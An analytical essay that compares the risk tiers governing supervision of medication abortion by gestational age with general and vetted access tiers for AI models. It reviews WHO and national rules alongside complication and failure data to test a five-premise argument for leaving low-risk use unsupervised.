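# Supervision by risk tier in medication abortion, and what it shows about tiered access to AI models

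## The comparison and the premises it depends on

Medication abortion ends a pregnancy with medicines, usually mifepristone followed by misoprostol. The World Health Organization (WHO) and some national regulators let people take these medicines at home early in pregnancy, without a health worker's direct supervision, and call for more supervision later. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models also divide access by risk. Anyone who signs up may use a model with its safeguards on, but only users the developer has vetted can use the strongest abilities in hacking or biology. A defender of open access to ordinary AI models could cite the medical practice as a precedent for letting people manage largely by themselves below a set level of risk, even in a field where the physical danger is real.

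People disagree deeply about whether abortion is permissible, and complication rates cannot settle that question. The comparison with AI is only about when a safety rule need not require a supervisor.

### Medication abortion, gestational age and supervision

The patient first takes mifepristone, which blocks progesterone, the hormone that sustains a pregnancy, and later takes misoprostol, which makes the uterus contract. The effect resembles a miscarriage. According to Devex's *For the first time, WHO recommends telemedicine for abortion*, WHO has recommended medication abortion since 2003, and around that time its advice still left all abortions to physicians in hospitals. As evidence of safety built up, the practice moved into primary care and then, for early pregnancies, partly into the home.

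"Early" here refers to gestational age, which clinicians count from the first day of the last menstrual period. Conception usually occurs about two weeks after that day, so someone who is ten weeks pregnant by this count conceived roughly eight weeks ago. The convention is practical because many people can name the date of their last period and, as Balest notes in *Gestational Age*, almost nobody outside assisted reproduction knows the date of conception for certain. The count is less reliable when periods are irregular, and a first-trimester ultrasound can then give a better estimate. US obstetricians replace the menstrual date with the scan date if the two differ by more than five days before nine weeks, or by more than seven days from nine weeks to just under sixteen. A discrepancy of that size hardly matters at six weeks but can matter a good deal to someone close to a gestational limit.

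Supervision means that a trained health worker is involved before or during use. WHO's *Recommendations and best practice statements across the continuum of abortion care* divides the process into three tasks: judging eligibility (how far along the pregnancy is and whether there are any contraindications), taking the medicines, and judging whether they worked. Self-management means doing some or all of these tasks without direct supervision, and WHO recommends it as an option before 12 weeks of pregnancy.

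WHO expects people to have access to support even when they manage an abortion "unsupervised". Its *Abortion* fact sheet (2025) makes safe self-management conditional on accurate information, quality medicines and a trained health worker's support for anyone who needs or wants it. The recommendation itself adds access to a health-care facility and referral. Most people have professional help with some tasks and do others themselves. In no-test telemedicine, for example, a clinician prescribes remotely based on the patient's history, without a routine scan or examination, and the patient then takes the medicines at home with no professional present.

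The evidence for the three tasks is uneven. WHO found high-certainty evidence that people with a suitable pregnancy test judge the success of the abortion as effectively as health workers do. The evidence on taking the medicines alone was of moderate certainty for effectiveness and low certainty for safety. The evidence on judging one's own eligibility was of low certainty throughout and came from four studies in three countries. WHO had previously accepted self-assessed eligibility only within rigorous research, but now recommends it outright, partly because its panel gave weight to feasibility and women's own preferences. WHO's *Abortion care guideline, 2nd ed* (2024) also recommends strongly against requiring an ultrasound scan beforehand, based on evidence of very low certainty. The strength of a WHO recommendation is therefore a poor guide to the strength of its evidence, and the evidence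 is weakest on sorting people by eligibility, the task that any tiered system depends on.

### General and verified access to AI models

General access means that anyone who signs up can use a model, with the developer's standard safeguards on. Claude Fable 5, which the developer Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, is an example. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that the model's protections block some high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology and route the user to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This kind of automatic filter is called a safeguard classifier. Anthropic set it cautiously at launch and accepted that it would turn away some legitimate security work.

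Under verified access, people or organisations that the developer has vetted can use a more capable or less restricted model. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 this way to participants in a restricted programme that by then covered more than 200 companies and governments.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains why a developer would vet users when a filter can already read their requests. A request to find vulnerabilities in a piece of code may come from the engineer who will repair it or from someone who wants to break in, and the words can be identical, so knowing who is asking adds information that the text lacks.

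The general idea is older than these programmes. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed that developers keep their models on their own servers and let people use them remotely, allowing some uses and blocking others. The developer can then write rules into the software, screen users, and withdraw any ability that proves dangerous. None of this works well for an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, because anyone with a copy can retrain it to remove the restrictions.

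For AI models, supervision means vetting the user or having a person review the use. General access therefore counts as unsupervised, even though a safeguard classifier screens the requests. This seems a fair match for the medical case, where self-management also relies on background protections. One difference is that the pregnant person counts her own weeks and generally benefits from an honest count, whereas under general access the classifier does the sorting and some users are trying to get past it.

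### Earlier comparisons with drug regulation

Writers on AI policy have compared AI with medicines for years, mostly by reference to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Food and drug regulations*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), cites Andrew Tutt's 2017 article "An FDA for Algorithms" as a general statement of the analogy. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) drew on 20 expert interviews and concluded that foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, are at least as complex as the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. It recommended that regulators approve them before release. It also noted that the comparison is limited because the FDA mostly judges a device for a narrow use, which foundation models don't have. The AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for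 AI regulation* goes further and argues that FDA-style rules suit particular AI applications better than the base models underneath them.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, give the most careful treatment. They define approval regulation as a regime in which a firm must test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. They argue that this works for drugs because the regulator can identify the product and the firms, knows most of the ways a drug can hurt someone, and can see that testing is taking place. Frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models) fits these conditions badly, in their view, because anyone along the supply chain can modify a model and change its risks, and nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong. They describe the present situation and leave open that institutions could develop to close the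 gap.

The analogy reached the White House in May 2026, when Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quoted the economic adviser Kevin Hassett as wanting new models proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". The order that followed made review voluntary, and Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported that the final text cut the review period from 90 days to 30. A commentator at Just Security read the order as a rejection of an FDA for AI and regretted that rejection. The Cato Institute objected to vetting itself, arguing that an agency with power over releases would invite industry capture and political retaliation.

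Nearly all of this debate is about approval, meaning whether a product may reach the public at all. Regulators that allow home use of abortion pills have already approved them, and the remaining question is who must be involved when someone takes them. Access tiers for AI are more like rules about who must be involved than like approval. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) states the corresponding principle for AI, that access should narrow as capability, autonomy and potential harm rise, but does not derive it from medicine. None of these works builds its case on medication abortion. The argument that follows is a reconstruction from the two practices, and nobody cited above has defended it in this form.

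### The argument in five premises

1. Risk rises with a quantity that sorts cases into tiers.
2. Sorting works without supervision, with few and tolerable errors.
3. Outcomes in the low tier are as good without supervision as with it.
4. The harm that remains falls mainly on the person who accepted it, and is treatable.
5. Evidence gathered now will hold for later cases.

*Conclusion:* the low tier needs no supervision.

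The conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because it leaves every other protection in place, including medicine quality and emergency care for medication abortion and safeguard classifiers for AI models.

For premise 1, medicine has an unusually convenient quantity, a single number that moves at a known pace. (Even so, a contraindication can rule someone out at any week.) AI has no such number. Toh and Jain score a system on capability, autonomy, the stakes of its domain, and its use and safety record. Each score indicates a tier from 1 to 3, and the system goes into the highest tier that any of them indicates:

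T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

A modest model with wide freedom to act on its own can therefore fall in the top tier. It is also less clear what counts as a "case" in AI than in medicine, where all the sorting applies to a single pregnancy. In AI, a capability threshold, the level of ability at which stricter safeguards apply, sorts models, while a classifier sorts requests and verification sorts people.

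The word "tolerable" does much of the work in premise 2, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let e be the share of low-tier cases that really belong higher, L the average harm in a correctly sorted case, and H the average harm in a missorted one. Average harm in the low tier is then

(1 − e)L + eH

Suppose one case in a hundred is missorted. If H is ten times L, the average harm rises by about 9 percent, which many people would accept. If H is ten thousand times L, the average harm is about a hundred times higher, and the errors account for nearly all of it. These figures are invented, but they show that an error rate is of little use without knowing how much harm an error can do.

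Premise 3 can be true of a risky activity, provided that a supervisor would not have made it safer. Testing it requires comparing outcomes with and without supervision. Even if premise 3 is true, premise 4 is still needed, because a study counts only the outcomes it sets out to measure, usually in the people it enrolled. It can miss a harm that is very rare or that falls on somebody else. Under premise 4, any harm the study missed is limited to people who chose the risk and can get treatment. For AI, the worry is third-party harm, meaning harm to people other than the user, such as the owner of a hacked computer.

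The moral dispute over abortion also affects premise 4. As a claim about medical complications, the premise concerns the patient. But someone who regards the fetus as a person with a claim to protection will reject the premise, because in their view the gravest harm falls on a party who accepted nothing. The comparison can still be made for medical complications alone, but only if that restriction is stated.

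Premise 5 is well supported in medicine because the molecule stays the same. Carpenter and Ezell note that regulators can pool the experience of thousands of patients because the product and the experience are comparable from one patient to the next. An AI product, by contrast, may change between the study and the decision. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) notes that clinical AI systems can shift through updates, retraining or new data. Drug regulation also falls short on follow-up research. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later firms had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to further research.

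### What a precedent can establish

The "precedent" of medication abortion is an analogy in the legal sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, a court follows a precedent because the new case is the same in the relevant respects, and follows an analogy because the new case is similar. A precedent also has practical authority, which means that later courts must apply or distinguish it even if they think it mistaken. WHO's guidance doesn't bind AI developers in this way. At most it has theoretical authority, because a panel reviewed the evidence and this is some reason to think that the panel got the medical question right.

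An argument from analogy starts from known similarities between two domains and infers that a further feature of one is also present in the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) treats such a conclusion as only plausible, and gives an example from pharmacology. In 1934 a researcher named Schaumann was testing meperidine, a compound similar in structure to morphine. He saw that it made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously known only from morphine, and guessed that it might also dull pain. The effect on the tails justified only the guess, and tests on animals and then on people were needed to show that the drug relieved pain.

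The abortion rules show that a health authority can set a threshold, let people judge for themselves whether they fall below it, withdraw direct supervision there and study the results. They are a counterexample to the claim that a dangerous product always needs a supervisor at the point of use. But they provide no estimate of how often people misuse a general-access AI model, or how badly. Even within medicine, risk figures for one situation do not always apply to another, and WHO notes that it had more evidence on self-management before 10 weeks of pregnancy than after. A complication rate from the ninth week cannot be used as the rate for the fourteenth, let alone as the rate at which a chatbot helps somebody write malware.

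Courts can decline to follow an earlier decision, without calling it wrong, by pointing to a factual difference that justifies a narrower ruling. Similarly, someone can consistently accept home use of abortion pills and still want vetting for AI users if they can name a difference that bears on one of the five premises. The fact that a misused model can injure strangers would count, because it bears on premise 4, but the fact that AI is software and mifepristone is a drug would not. Finding that a premise fails can be informative, as *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues about a different comparison, and the remedy depends on which premise it is. If only premise 5 failed, for instance, a developer could keep its low tier unsupervised and retest each new model before extending the same terms to it.

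## Gestational age as the measure of risk, and the rules built on it

Premise 1 requires risk to rise with some quantity that can sort cases into tiers. In medication abortion that quantity is gestational age, and health authorities have set thresholds at 10 and 12 weeks. Risk could jump at those thresholds or rise steadily through them, and either would satisfy the premise. But if the rise is steady, an authority has no natural break to adopt and must choose a threshold and defend it.

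### WHO's line at 12 weeks

WHO's *Self-management Recommendation 50* covers self-management of any or all of the three tasks before 12 weeks. WHO sets no requirement about where the tasks take place.

In its practical advice, WHO says that the medicines provided must include painkillers and that health workers should encourage women with irregular periods to get help dating the pregnancy. Women who manage their own abortions should know how to handle bleeding at home and be able to get emergency care, and a health worker or facility should be available to confirm that the abortion is complete. WHO also warns health systems not to treat self-management as a substitute for services that don't function.

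In a note on who may provide early medication abortion, WHO says the available evidence on independent provision by non-physicians covers pregnancies of up to 10 weeks, or 70 days. The unsupervised tier therefore extends almost two weeks past the point where most of its evidence ends, which is a modest extrapolation.

WHO's *Abortion care guideline* (2022) lists a wide range of suitable providers for medication abortion before 12 weeks, from the pregnant person herself to specialist doctors. From 12 weeks, the list no longer includes the pregnant person, community health workers, pharmacists or pharmacy workers. The guideline recommends generalist and specialist doctors without conditions at this stage, but nurses, midwives, auxiliary nurses and practitioners of traditional medicine may provide the treatment only where they have easy access to surgical backup for an incomplete abortion or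 other complication. WHO's panel had little direct evidence about any of these groups and reasoned mostly from the skills they already have. For example, a generalist doctor who removes placentas by hand after difficult births can presumably deal with retained tissue after an abortion.

WHO has softened its wording on the place of care. Its *Health worker roles in providing safe abortion care and post-abortion contraception* (2015) required medication abortions beyond 12 weeks to take place in facilities with provision for an inpatient stay. The 2022 guideline no longer mentions an inpatient stay. It describes abortion from 12 weeks as something clinicians have "practised and researched as a facility-based procedure", and adds that women should remain under observation until the process is complete. The 2022 wording still stands because, according to WHO's *Abortion care guideline* (2025),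 the second edition updated only the remarks on Recommendation 22, which concerns health workers who refuse to take part on grounds of conscience.

"Practised and researched" is an odd basis for a safety rule. WHO reports that clinicians have done and studied the procedure after 12 weeks in facilities. It does not report that home use after 12 weeks went badly when people tried it. The 12-week limit reflects where the research on home use stops at least as much as where home use becomes dangerous.

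### Supervision and permission

WHO uses a line at 12 weeks to decide who should be involved in an abortion, but it recommends against any law that prohibits abortion on the basis of gestational age. It reviewed 21 studies from seven countries and found that such limits delayed access, especially for women who were close to the limit or lived far from a clinic. It also found that they were associated with higher maternal mortality. WHO considers it safe to end a pregnancy at any gestational age, although the method may have to change, and it calls legal limits "not evidence-based".

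The studies behind that last judgement looked only at what happens to women under gestational limits. They could not test the view that a fetus gains a stronger claim to protection as it develops, which is another reason for a limit. Someone who holds that view can reject WHO's position on bans and still accept what it says about supervision and patient safety.

Gestational age also has to be measured more precisely when a line sets a legal limit than when it only sets the level of supervision. An error of a few days near a supervision line slightly changes a patient's chance of needing treatment, but near a legal limit it can turn a lawful abortion into a criminal offence. WHO notes that legal limits may lead clinics to use ultrasound to verify gestational age when there is no clinical need for it.

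### Limits on home use in three jurisdictions

England and Wales set a lower limit for home use than WHO does. *Complications from abortions in England* (2023), from the UK government's Office for Health Improvement and Disparities, records that Parliament voted in March 2022 to let eligible women take one or both medicines at home up to 10 weeks, after a telephone or online consultation. Scotland permits home use up to 12 weeks. *Early medical abortion at home up to 12 weeks is safe*, from the Institute for Regeneration and Repair, reports a study of that practice by researchers in Edinburgh, who want the rest of the UK to adopt the Scottish limit. The limit in England and Wales was still 10 weeks in October 2025, according to Scimex's *At-home medical abortion safe up to 12 weeks* (2025).

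In the United States, the label that the FDA approved for mifepristone in 2016 covers pregnancies through 70 days. A label describes the use for which the agency has accepted the evidence. Clinicians may prescribe beyond it, though state law can be much stricter, and several states ban nearly all abortions. In the trade-press report *People can safely self-manage medication abortion after 10 weeks*, a researcher named Jayaweera says that some US providers offer medication abortion throughout pregnancy but most prescribing stops at about nine weeks.

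| | Home use up to | Nature of the limit | Professional involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | 11 weeks 6 days | Recommendation, not binding | Available to anyone who needs or wants it |
| England and Wales | 10 weeks | Statute | Consultation beforehand, which may be remote |
| Scotland | 11 weeks 6 days | National rule on home use | Consultation beforehand, which may be remote |
| United States | 10 weeks (70 days) | FDA label, with state law on top | A prescriber |

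All three jurisdictions keep a clinician involved in judging eligibility, whereas WHO's Recommendation 50 lets the pregnant person do that as well. The jurisdictions have mainly relaxed their rules on taking the medicines. For a defender of open AI access who cites "home abortion" as a case of people sorting themselves into the low-risk tier, WHO's recommendation is a stronger example than the national rules.

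At 11 weeks of pregnancy, a woman may take the medicines at home in Dumfries, Scotland, but not in Carlisle, about 35 miles away in England. Biology alone cannot have set both limits. NICE, which writes clinical guidance for England, cited the legal limit on taking misoprostol at home as its reason for making separate recommendations for women up to 9 weeks and 6 days and women at 10 weeks. The evidence its committee reviewed showed no difference in the risk of serious complications between women who took mifepristone by 9 weeks and those who took it in the following week. NICE then listed completing an abortion at home between 10 and 12 weeks as a question for research.

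### Why risk rises with gestation

As pregnancy advances, the uterus and placenta grow and receive more blood. There is more tissue to expel, so some of it is more likely to stay behind. Retained tissue can keep the uterus from contracting firmly enough to close the blood vessels where the placenta was attached, which can cause heavy bleeding. Pain also increases with gestational age, and later in pregnancy the process resembles labour.

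A rarer danger is uterine rupture, in which the wall of the uterus tears. Misoprostol is a prostaglandin, and the uterus becomes more sensitive to these drugs as pregnancy goes on, so contractions can become too strong. WHO advises particular caution for people with a uterine scar from earlier surgery, such as a caesarean section, and says health systems should be ready to give emergency treatment for a rupture at later gestational ages.

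These problems differ in urgency. If the medicines fail and the pregnancy continues, the patient needs further treatment, but a few days' delay is rarely dangerous as long as somebody notices. A severe haemorrhage or a rupture may need surgery or a transfusion within the hour. A health worker at the bedside prevents few of these emergencies and mainly shortens the time to treatment. Supervision is therefore most useful where urgent complications are common, and the week limits should be judged by both how often the medicines fail and how often urgent complications occur.

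### Failure rates from the ninth to the twelfth week

The most useful studies gave the same treatment to women in neighbouring weeks of pregnancy. NEJM Clinician summarises one such trial, in which 629 women at six US clinics went home to complete the abortion. The treatment succeeded about as often in the tenth week (92.8 percent of women at 64 to 70 days) as in the ninth (93.5 percent at 57 to 63 days). In each group, 3 percent needed vacuum aspiration, a procedure that empties the uterus by suction.

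*A non-inferiority study of outpatient mifepristone-misoprostol medical abortion* compared women at 64 to 70 days of gestation with women at 71 to 77 days, the weeks on either side of the 10-week line. The success rate was 92.3 percent in the earlier group and 86.7 percent in the later one. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a gap of up to 6 percentage points. The observed gap was 5.6 points, but the upper confidence bound was 9.6, so they could not rule out a gap well above that limit.

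Nearly all the extra failures in the later group were continuing pregnancies, which rose from 3.6 to 8.7 percent. Subtracting those from all failures leaves 4.1 percent in the earlier group and 4.6 percent in the later one, mostly incomplete abortions and other reasons for surgery. Pain and bleeding were also similar in the two groups. This treatment seems to have started becoming less effective at ten weeks, with little sign of a sudden change in danger to the patient.

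A modified regimen reduced the gap in success rates between the tenth and eleventh weeks of pregnancy from 5.6 percentage points to 1.9. The reproductive-health research organisation Gynuity describes a review of clinic records from patients who received this regimen. Success was 99.6 percent in the tenth week, with one continuing pregnancy, and 97.7 percent in the eleventh, with three. These figures cover only patients who came back for follow-up and omit anyone who went elsewhere with a problem, so they probably overstate the regimen's success. This bias affects the gap between the weeks less than the success rates themselves.

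The evidence on actual home use between 10 and 12 weeks comes from Scotland. Contemporary OB/GYN (2025) reports that the Edinburgh researchers reviewed 371 abortions from April 2020 to March 2025, all between 10 weeks and 11 weeks 6 days. Of the 258 women who took the medicines at home, 251 had a complete abortion, as did 110 of the 113 who took them in hospital, a rate of 97.3 percent in both groups.

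| Gestational age | Complete without surgery | Continuing pregnancy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57–63 days | 93.5% | – | NEJM Clinician |
| 64–70 days | 92.8% | – | NEJM Clinician |
| 64–70 days | 92.3% | 3.6% | *A non-inferiority study of outpatient mifepristone-misoprostol medical abortion* |
| 71–77 days | 86.7% | 8.7% | *A non-inferiority study of outpatient mifepristone-misoprostol medical abortion* |
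| 64–70 days, modified regimen | 99.6% | 0.4% | Gynuity |
| 71–77 days, modified regimen | 97.7% | 1.4% | Gynuity |
| 70–83 days, at home | 97.3% | – | Contemporary OB/GYN |

Only rows from the same source are safe to compare, because the studies differed in their treatments, follow-up and definitions of success. The table therefore doesn't establish that Scottish women at 11 weeks did better than American women at 9. The Scottish comparison is also limited because the women chose between home and hospital, as Michelle Wise, an obstetrician at the University of Auckland, notes in comments published by Scimex. Those who expected trouble may have chosen the hospital, which would make home use look better than it is.

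There is also little research on these weeks. Ipas (2018), an organisation that promotes access to abortion, announced a review of medication abortion between 63 and 84 days. Its reviewers had considered more than 3,000 articles and found nine that met their criteria.

### Serious complications, and whether there is a step

Serious complications are much rarer than failed treatment, so measuring how they vary by week takes national statistics. NICE's *Patient decision aid user guide* gives the figures for England and Wales in 2018, counting events such as haemorrhage, sepsis and perforation of the uterus. Medication abortion led to 0.7 complications per 1,000 women at 3 to 9 weeks and 6.1 per 1,000 at 10 to 12 weeks. The corresponding rates for surgical abortion were 1.2 and 1.1.

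The surgical figures qualify premise 1. The risk of surgical abortion did not rise over the range of weeks in which the recorded risk of medication abortion rose almost ninefold. Gestational age predicts risk for a given method, so a rule that sorts patients by week is in effect sorting combinations of week and treatment. The modified regimen is further evidence of this.

Later figures show the rise continuing. For England in 2021, the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities reports 0.4 complications per 1,000 abortions of all kinds at 2 to 9 weeks and 23.8 per 1,000 at 20 weeks and over. Medication abortion had a rate of 0.3 at 2 to 9 weeks and 1.1 overall. Since 97 percent of medication abortions took place by 9 weeks, the remaining 3 percent must have had a rate of roughly 27 per 1,000 to pull the average up that far:

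(1.1 − 0.97 × 0.3) / 0.03 ≈ 27

The published figures are rounded, so the true value could be anywhere from about 20 to 36. Even so, about three quarters of the recorded complications came from 3 percent of the cases, which is a strong argument for concentrating supervision on later pregnancies, whatever the exact gestational cutoff.

Right To Life UK's *Complications rates 160 times higher for medical abortions at 20 weeks* presents the same statistics as a ratio. The group, which campaigns against abortion, compares medication abortion at 20 weeks and over with medication abortion before 10 weeks. Multiplying a base rate of 0.3 per 1,000 by 160 gives 48 per 1,000, or nearly 5 in 100. Both descriptions are accurate. The ratio shows how steeply risk climbs, but a patient or regulator would need the absolute rate to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

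A ninefold difference between neighbouring bands looks like a step at 10 weeks, but two wide bands can't distinguish a step from a steep slope. Most abortions in the early band happen well before its end. If 7 and 11 weeks are typical of the two bands, a steady rise of 72 percent a week would produce the 2018 figures with no step anywhere:

0.7 × 1.72⁴ ≈ 6.1

Risk cannot keep rising at that pace, because by week 20 it would reach about 800 per 1,000, many times the highest recorded rate. Either risk rises unusually steeply around 10 weeks and levels off later, or the recorded difference at that point is larger than the real one.

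The records may well undercount complications at home. The form that English and Welsh providers submit covers only complications up to the time of discharge. A woman who haemorrhages while completing her abortion on a ward has not yet been discharged, so the form covers it. If she completes it at home and goes to an emergency department, the provider may never hear about it, or may already have sent the form. More women complete at home before 10 weeks than after, so recording changes at about the same week as the place of care. The Office acknowledges that complications of home use are less likely to appear in these figures. It also reports that the recorded rate was stable at 1.6 to 1.7 per 1,000 before 2020 and dropped to 1.2 in 2020, while the rate based on hospital admissions only fluctuated.

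The figures also omit some problems that need treatment. The form's instructions exclude the removal of retained tissue from the complications providers count, so incomplete abortion is missing. The rate is much higher when the Office uses hospital admissions and includes it. Haemorrhage made up about two thirds of the complications that providers recorded in 2021. The weekly rates therefore mostly measure bleeding heavy enough to report, and are a poor guide to how often a patient will need further treatment.

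The Scottish study is too small to settle how large the rise at 10 weeks is. At the 2018 rate of 6.1 per 1,000, we would expect one or two serious complications among the 258 women at home and probably one or none among the 113 in hospital. The comparison might well miss even a doubling of the risk of a serious complication from home use.

The link between later gestation and severe complications also appears outside English records. *Abortion-related complications in Brazil* covered 1,683 women treated at 20 hospitals after an abortion or miscarriage. Life-threatening complications, relative to mild ones, were about three times as common from 13 weeks as before (confidence interval 1.4 to 6.7). Everyone in the sample was already a hospital patient, many had miscarried, and Brazilian law allows abortion only on narrow grounds, so the factor of three shouldn't be applied to supervised or legal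 home use.

The evidence favours a continuous rise in risk with gestational age rather than a jump at a particular week. The standard treatment fails noticeably more often in the eleventh week, but a better regimen removes most of that increase. Complications rise across the whole range, probably steeply around 10 weeks, though the records likely overstate the increase. There is no comparable test at 12 weeks, because WHO's recommended treatment and the usual place of care both change there, and any difference in outcomes could reflect those changes as well as gestation. At a nearby boundary, 14 weeks, WHO changes its recommended surgical method but allows flexibility between 12 and 16 weeks.

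Premise 1 therefore holds on the medical side, for a given method. Gestational age ranks cases by risk but does not determine where to divide the tiers. A health authority has to choose the dividing lines by weighing the risk it will accept against the burden of supervision, and in practice it also considers existing law and how far the studies extend. An AI developer who finds no natural break in a capability score faces the same choice as WHO. But the developer must first solve a harder problem, which is finding a score that ranks cases as reliably as gestational age does.

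### Use at and after 12 weeks

The best study beyond WHO's gestational-age cutoff is PRIMA, a Swedish randomised trial described in *First dose of misoprostol administration at home or in hospital* (2024). Six hospitals enrolled adults having a medication abortion at 85 to 153 days (12 weeks 1 day to 21 weeks 6 days) and randomly assigned them to take the first dose of misoprostol at home or in hospital. The researchers hoped that starting earlier, at home, would let more patients leave hospital the same day.

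Scimex's *Managing early medical abortion step at home safely reduces time spent* reports that 71 percent of the home group avoided an overnight stay, against 46 percent of the hospital group, in a trial of 435 participants. Day care could let countries with limited access to inpatient treatment expand their abortion care, according to University of Gothenburg's *Several advantages when medical abortion is started at home*. Two women in the home group completed the abortion before they reached hospital, or about 1 in 100 if the groups were of similar size. The researchers want patients to know about this possibility in advance.

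PRIMA is stronger evidence than the Scottish review because it assigned women to groups at random rather than letting them choose. But it moved only one step of the process into the home, and every participant was due in hospital for the rest. The trial therefore provides evidence about reducing supervision after 12 weeks, but little evidence about removing it. It is also relevant to the inpatient stay that WHO required in 2015, since most of the home group didn't need a night in hospital.

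An earlier South African study, *Clinical Outcomes and Women’s Experiences before and after the Introduction of Mifepristone*, followed women in the second trimester, 208 of whom had mifepristone as part of their treatment. Nearly all of the 208 took it at home and came to hospital later for misoprostol. None aborted before admission. This is a milder test of home treatment than the Swedish study, because mifepristone alone is much less likely than misoprostol to bring on the abortion, but it was done in public hospitals that had to ration beds.

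Some people complete later abortions without clinical supervision. *Safety and effectiveness of self-managed medication abortion provided using online telemedicine* analysed a year of outcomes from a US service that supplied the medicines outside the formal health system. It reports very few serious adverse events overall and presents its results as further evidence that self-management can be safe and effective beyond 10 weeks, though surgical intervention was more common in the later pregnancies. Most users had no ultrasound, so the study relied on their own reports of gestational age.

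*Abortion beyond 13 weeks in Argentina* examines how people sought medical care while self-managing abortions with support from Socorristas en Red, a feminist network whose members accompany people through abortions. These people had no clinical supervision, but they were not on their own. Jayaweera makes the same point about her research on self-management after 10 weeks, in which partner groups provided information and support. Such results support replacing a clinician with a trained lay helper more strongly than they support giving someone only the pills and a leaflet.

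The people in these later studies also differ from those in the Swedish trial. Where abortion is restricted, legal and financial barriers delay abortions, so a larger share take place after the first trimester. Jayaweera adds that the risk of prosecution grows later in pregnancy, when a pregnancy is harder to hide. Someone who fears arrest may put off going to hospital with heavy bleeding. That could make self-management more dangerous, but if she never appears in the records, they could make it look safer.

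To decide whether its 12-week line could move, WHO would benefit most from knowing what share of people who begin treatment at home after 12 weeks, with no admission planned, would need a facility. PRIMA and the South African study can't provide this figure, because both included a hospital admission in the treatment.

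## Outcomes of early medication abortion without direct supervision

Premise 3 is the claim that outcomes in the low tier are as good without supervision as with it. Researchers have mostly tested parts of this claim separately. Some studies dropped the scan and the clinic visit but kept a prescriber, while others followed people who had no clinician but could phone a trained volunteer. The largest study with a direct comparison group removed relatively little supervision.

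### The English and Welsh cohort

Until March 2020, anyone having a medication abortion in Great Britain had to visit a clinic, have an ultrasound scan and take the mifepristone there. Emergency pandemic orders then allowed remote consultations and let patients take both medicines at home. *Effectiveness, safety and acceptability of no‐test medical abortion* (Aiken, Lohr and colleagues, 2021) compared patients before and after the change at the three largest abortion providers in England. The 52,142 cases it covered made up 85 percent of all medication abortions in England and Wales over the study period.

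All 22,158 patients treated in January and February 2020 had an in-person assessment and a scan. The 29,984 treated between April and June started with a phone or video call, under a hybrid model. Patients qualified for no-test telemedicine if they were under 10 weeks pregnant, based on the date of their last period, and had a low risk of ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo implants outside the uterus. Telemedicine patients, 18,435 in all, received their medicines by post or collected them. The other 11,549 went to a clinic.

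| | In person with scan (22,158) | Hybrid model (29,984) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete without surgery | 98.2% | 98.8% |
| Haemorrhage needing transfusion | 8 (0.04%) | 7 (0.02%) |
| Infection needing admission, major surgery or death | 0 | 0 |
| Ectopic pregnancies, all | 39 | 49 |
| Ectopic pregnancies managed after the abortion medicines | 2 | 10 |
| Mean wait for treatment | 10.7 days | 6.5 days |
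| Treated at 6 weeks or earlier | 25% | 40% |

Patients in both groups took misoprostol at home, so most of the pain and bleeding happened there. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether having a nurse at the bedside helps. The groups differed in the assessment beforehand and in where patients took mifepristone. A clinician still decided who could have the medicines, and patients could call a 24-hour phone line afterwards, so they were still supervised remotely.

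Total ectopic pregnancies matched under both models, and clinicians found most of them before treatment. But the number managed after treatment rose from 2 to 10, or from about 1 in 11,000 patients to 1 in 3,000. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.123), but twelve cases are too few to rule out a real increase, which is what one would expect from dropping routine scans. Aiken and colleagues respond that the medicines have no effect on an ectopic pregnancy and that the priority is to find it before it does harm. They also suggest that earlier treatment may help clinicians find some cases sooner.

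Supervision meant to make treatment safer can also make it slightly more dangerous if it delays treatment by several days, because risk rises with gestational age. The average wait fell by 4.2 days under the hybrid model. Aiken and colleagues acknowledge that changed behaviour in the pandemic may explain some of the shift towards earlier treatment, but waiting times in most other parts of the health service were getting longer.

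A private clinic visit can also give staff a chance to notice that a partner or parent is pressuring a patient, and the medical outcomes would not show whether staff had missed this. The closest evidence is a survey question about privacy. None of the 1,243 patients who answered it reported being unable to talk in private, which is reassuring, though a patient under pressure might not admit it in a survey.

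### What the comparison could and could not establish

Aiken and colleagues describe their main analysis as a test of non-inferiority, meaning a test of whether the new service is no worse than the old one by any amount that matters. The usual method is to choose a margin in advance, written δ, and then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies above −δ:

lower limit of (new success rate − old success rate) > −δ

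The American study of abortions in the eleventh week, described earlier, used this method with a margin of 6 percentage points. Aiken and colleagues stated no margin. They tested whether the hybrid model was worse, found no evidence that it was (P > 0.999 for success, P = 0.557 for serious adverse events), and concluded that it was not inferior. This reasoning is incomplete, because a very small study would usually find no evidence of a difference even if there were one.

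The published counts show a treatment success rate about 0.5 percentage points higher under the hybrid model, with an approximate 95 percent confidence interval of 0.3 to 0.7, before any adjustment for differences between the patients. This result would satisfy any noninferiority margin, including zero.

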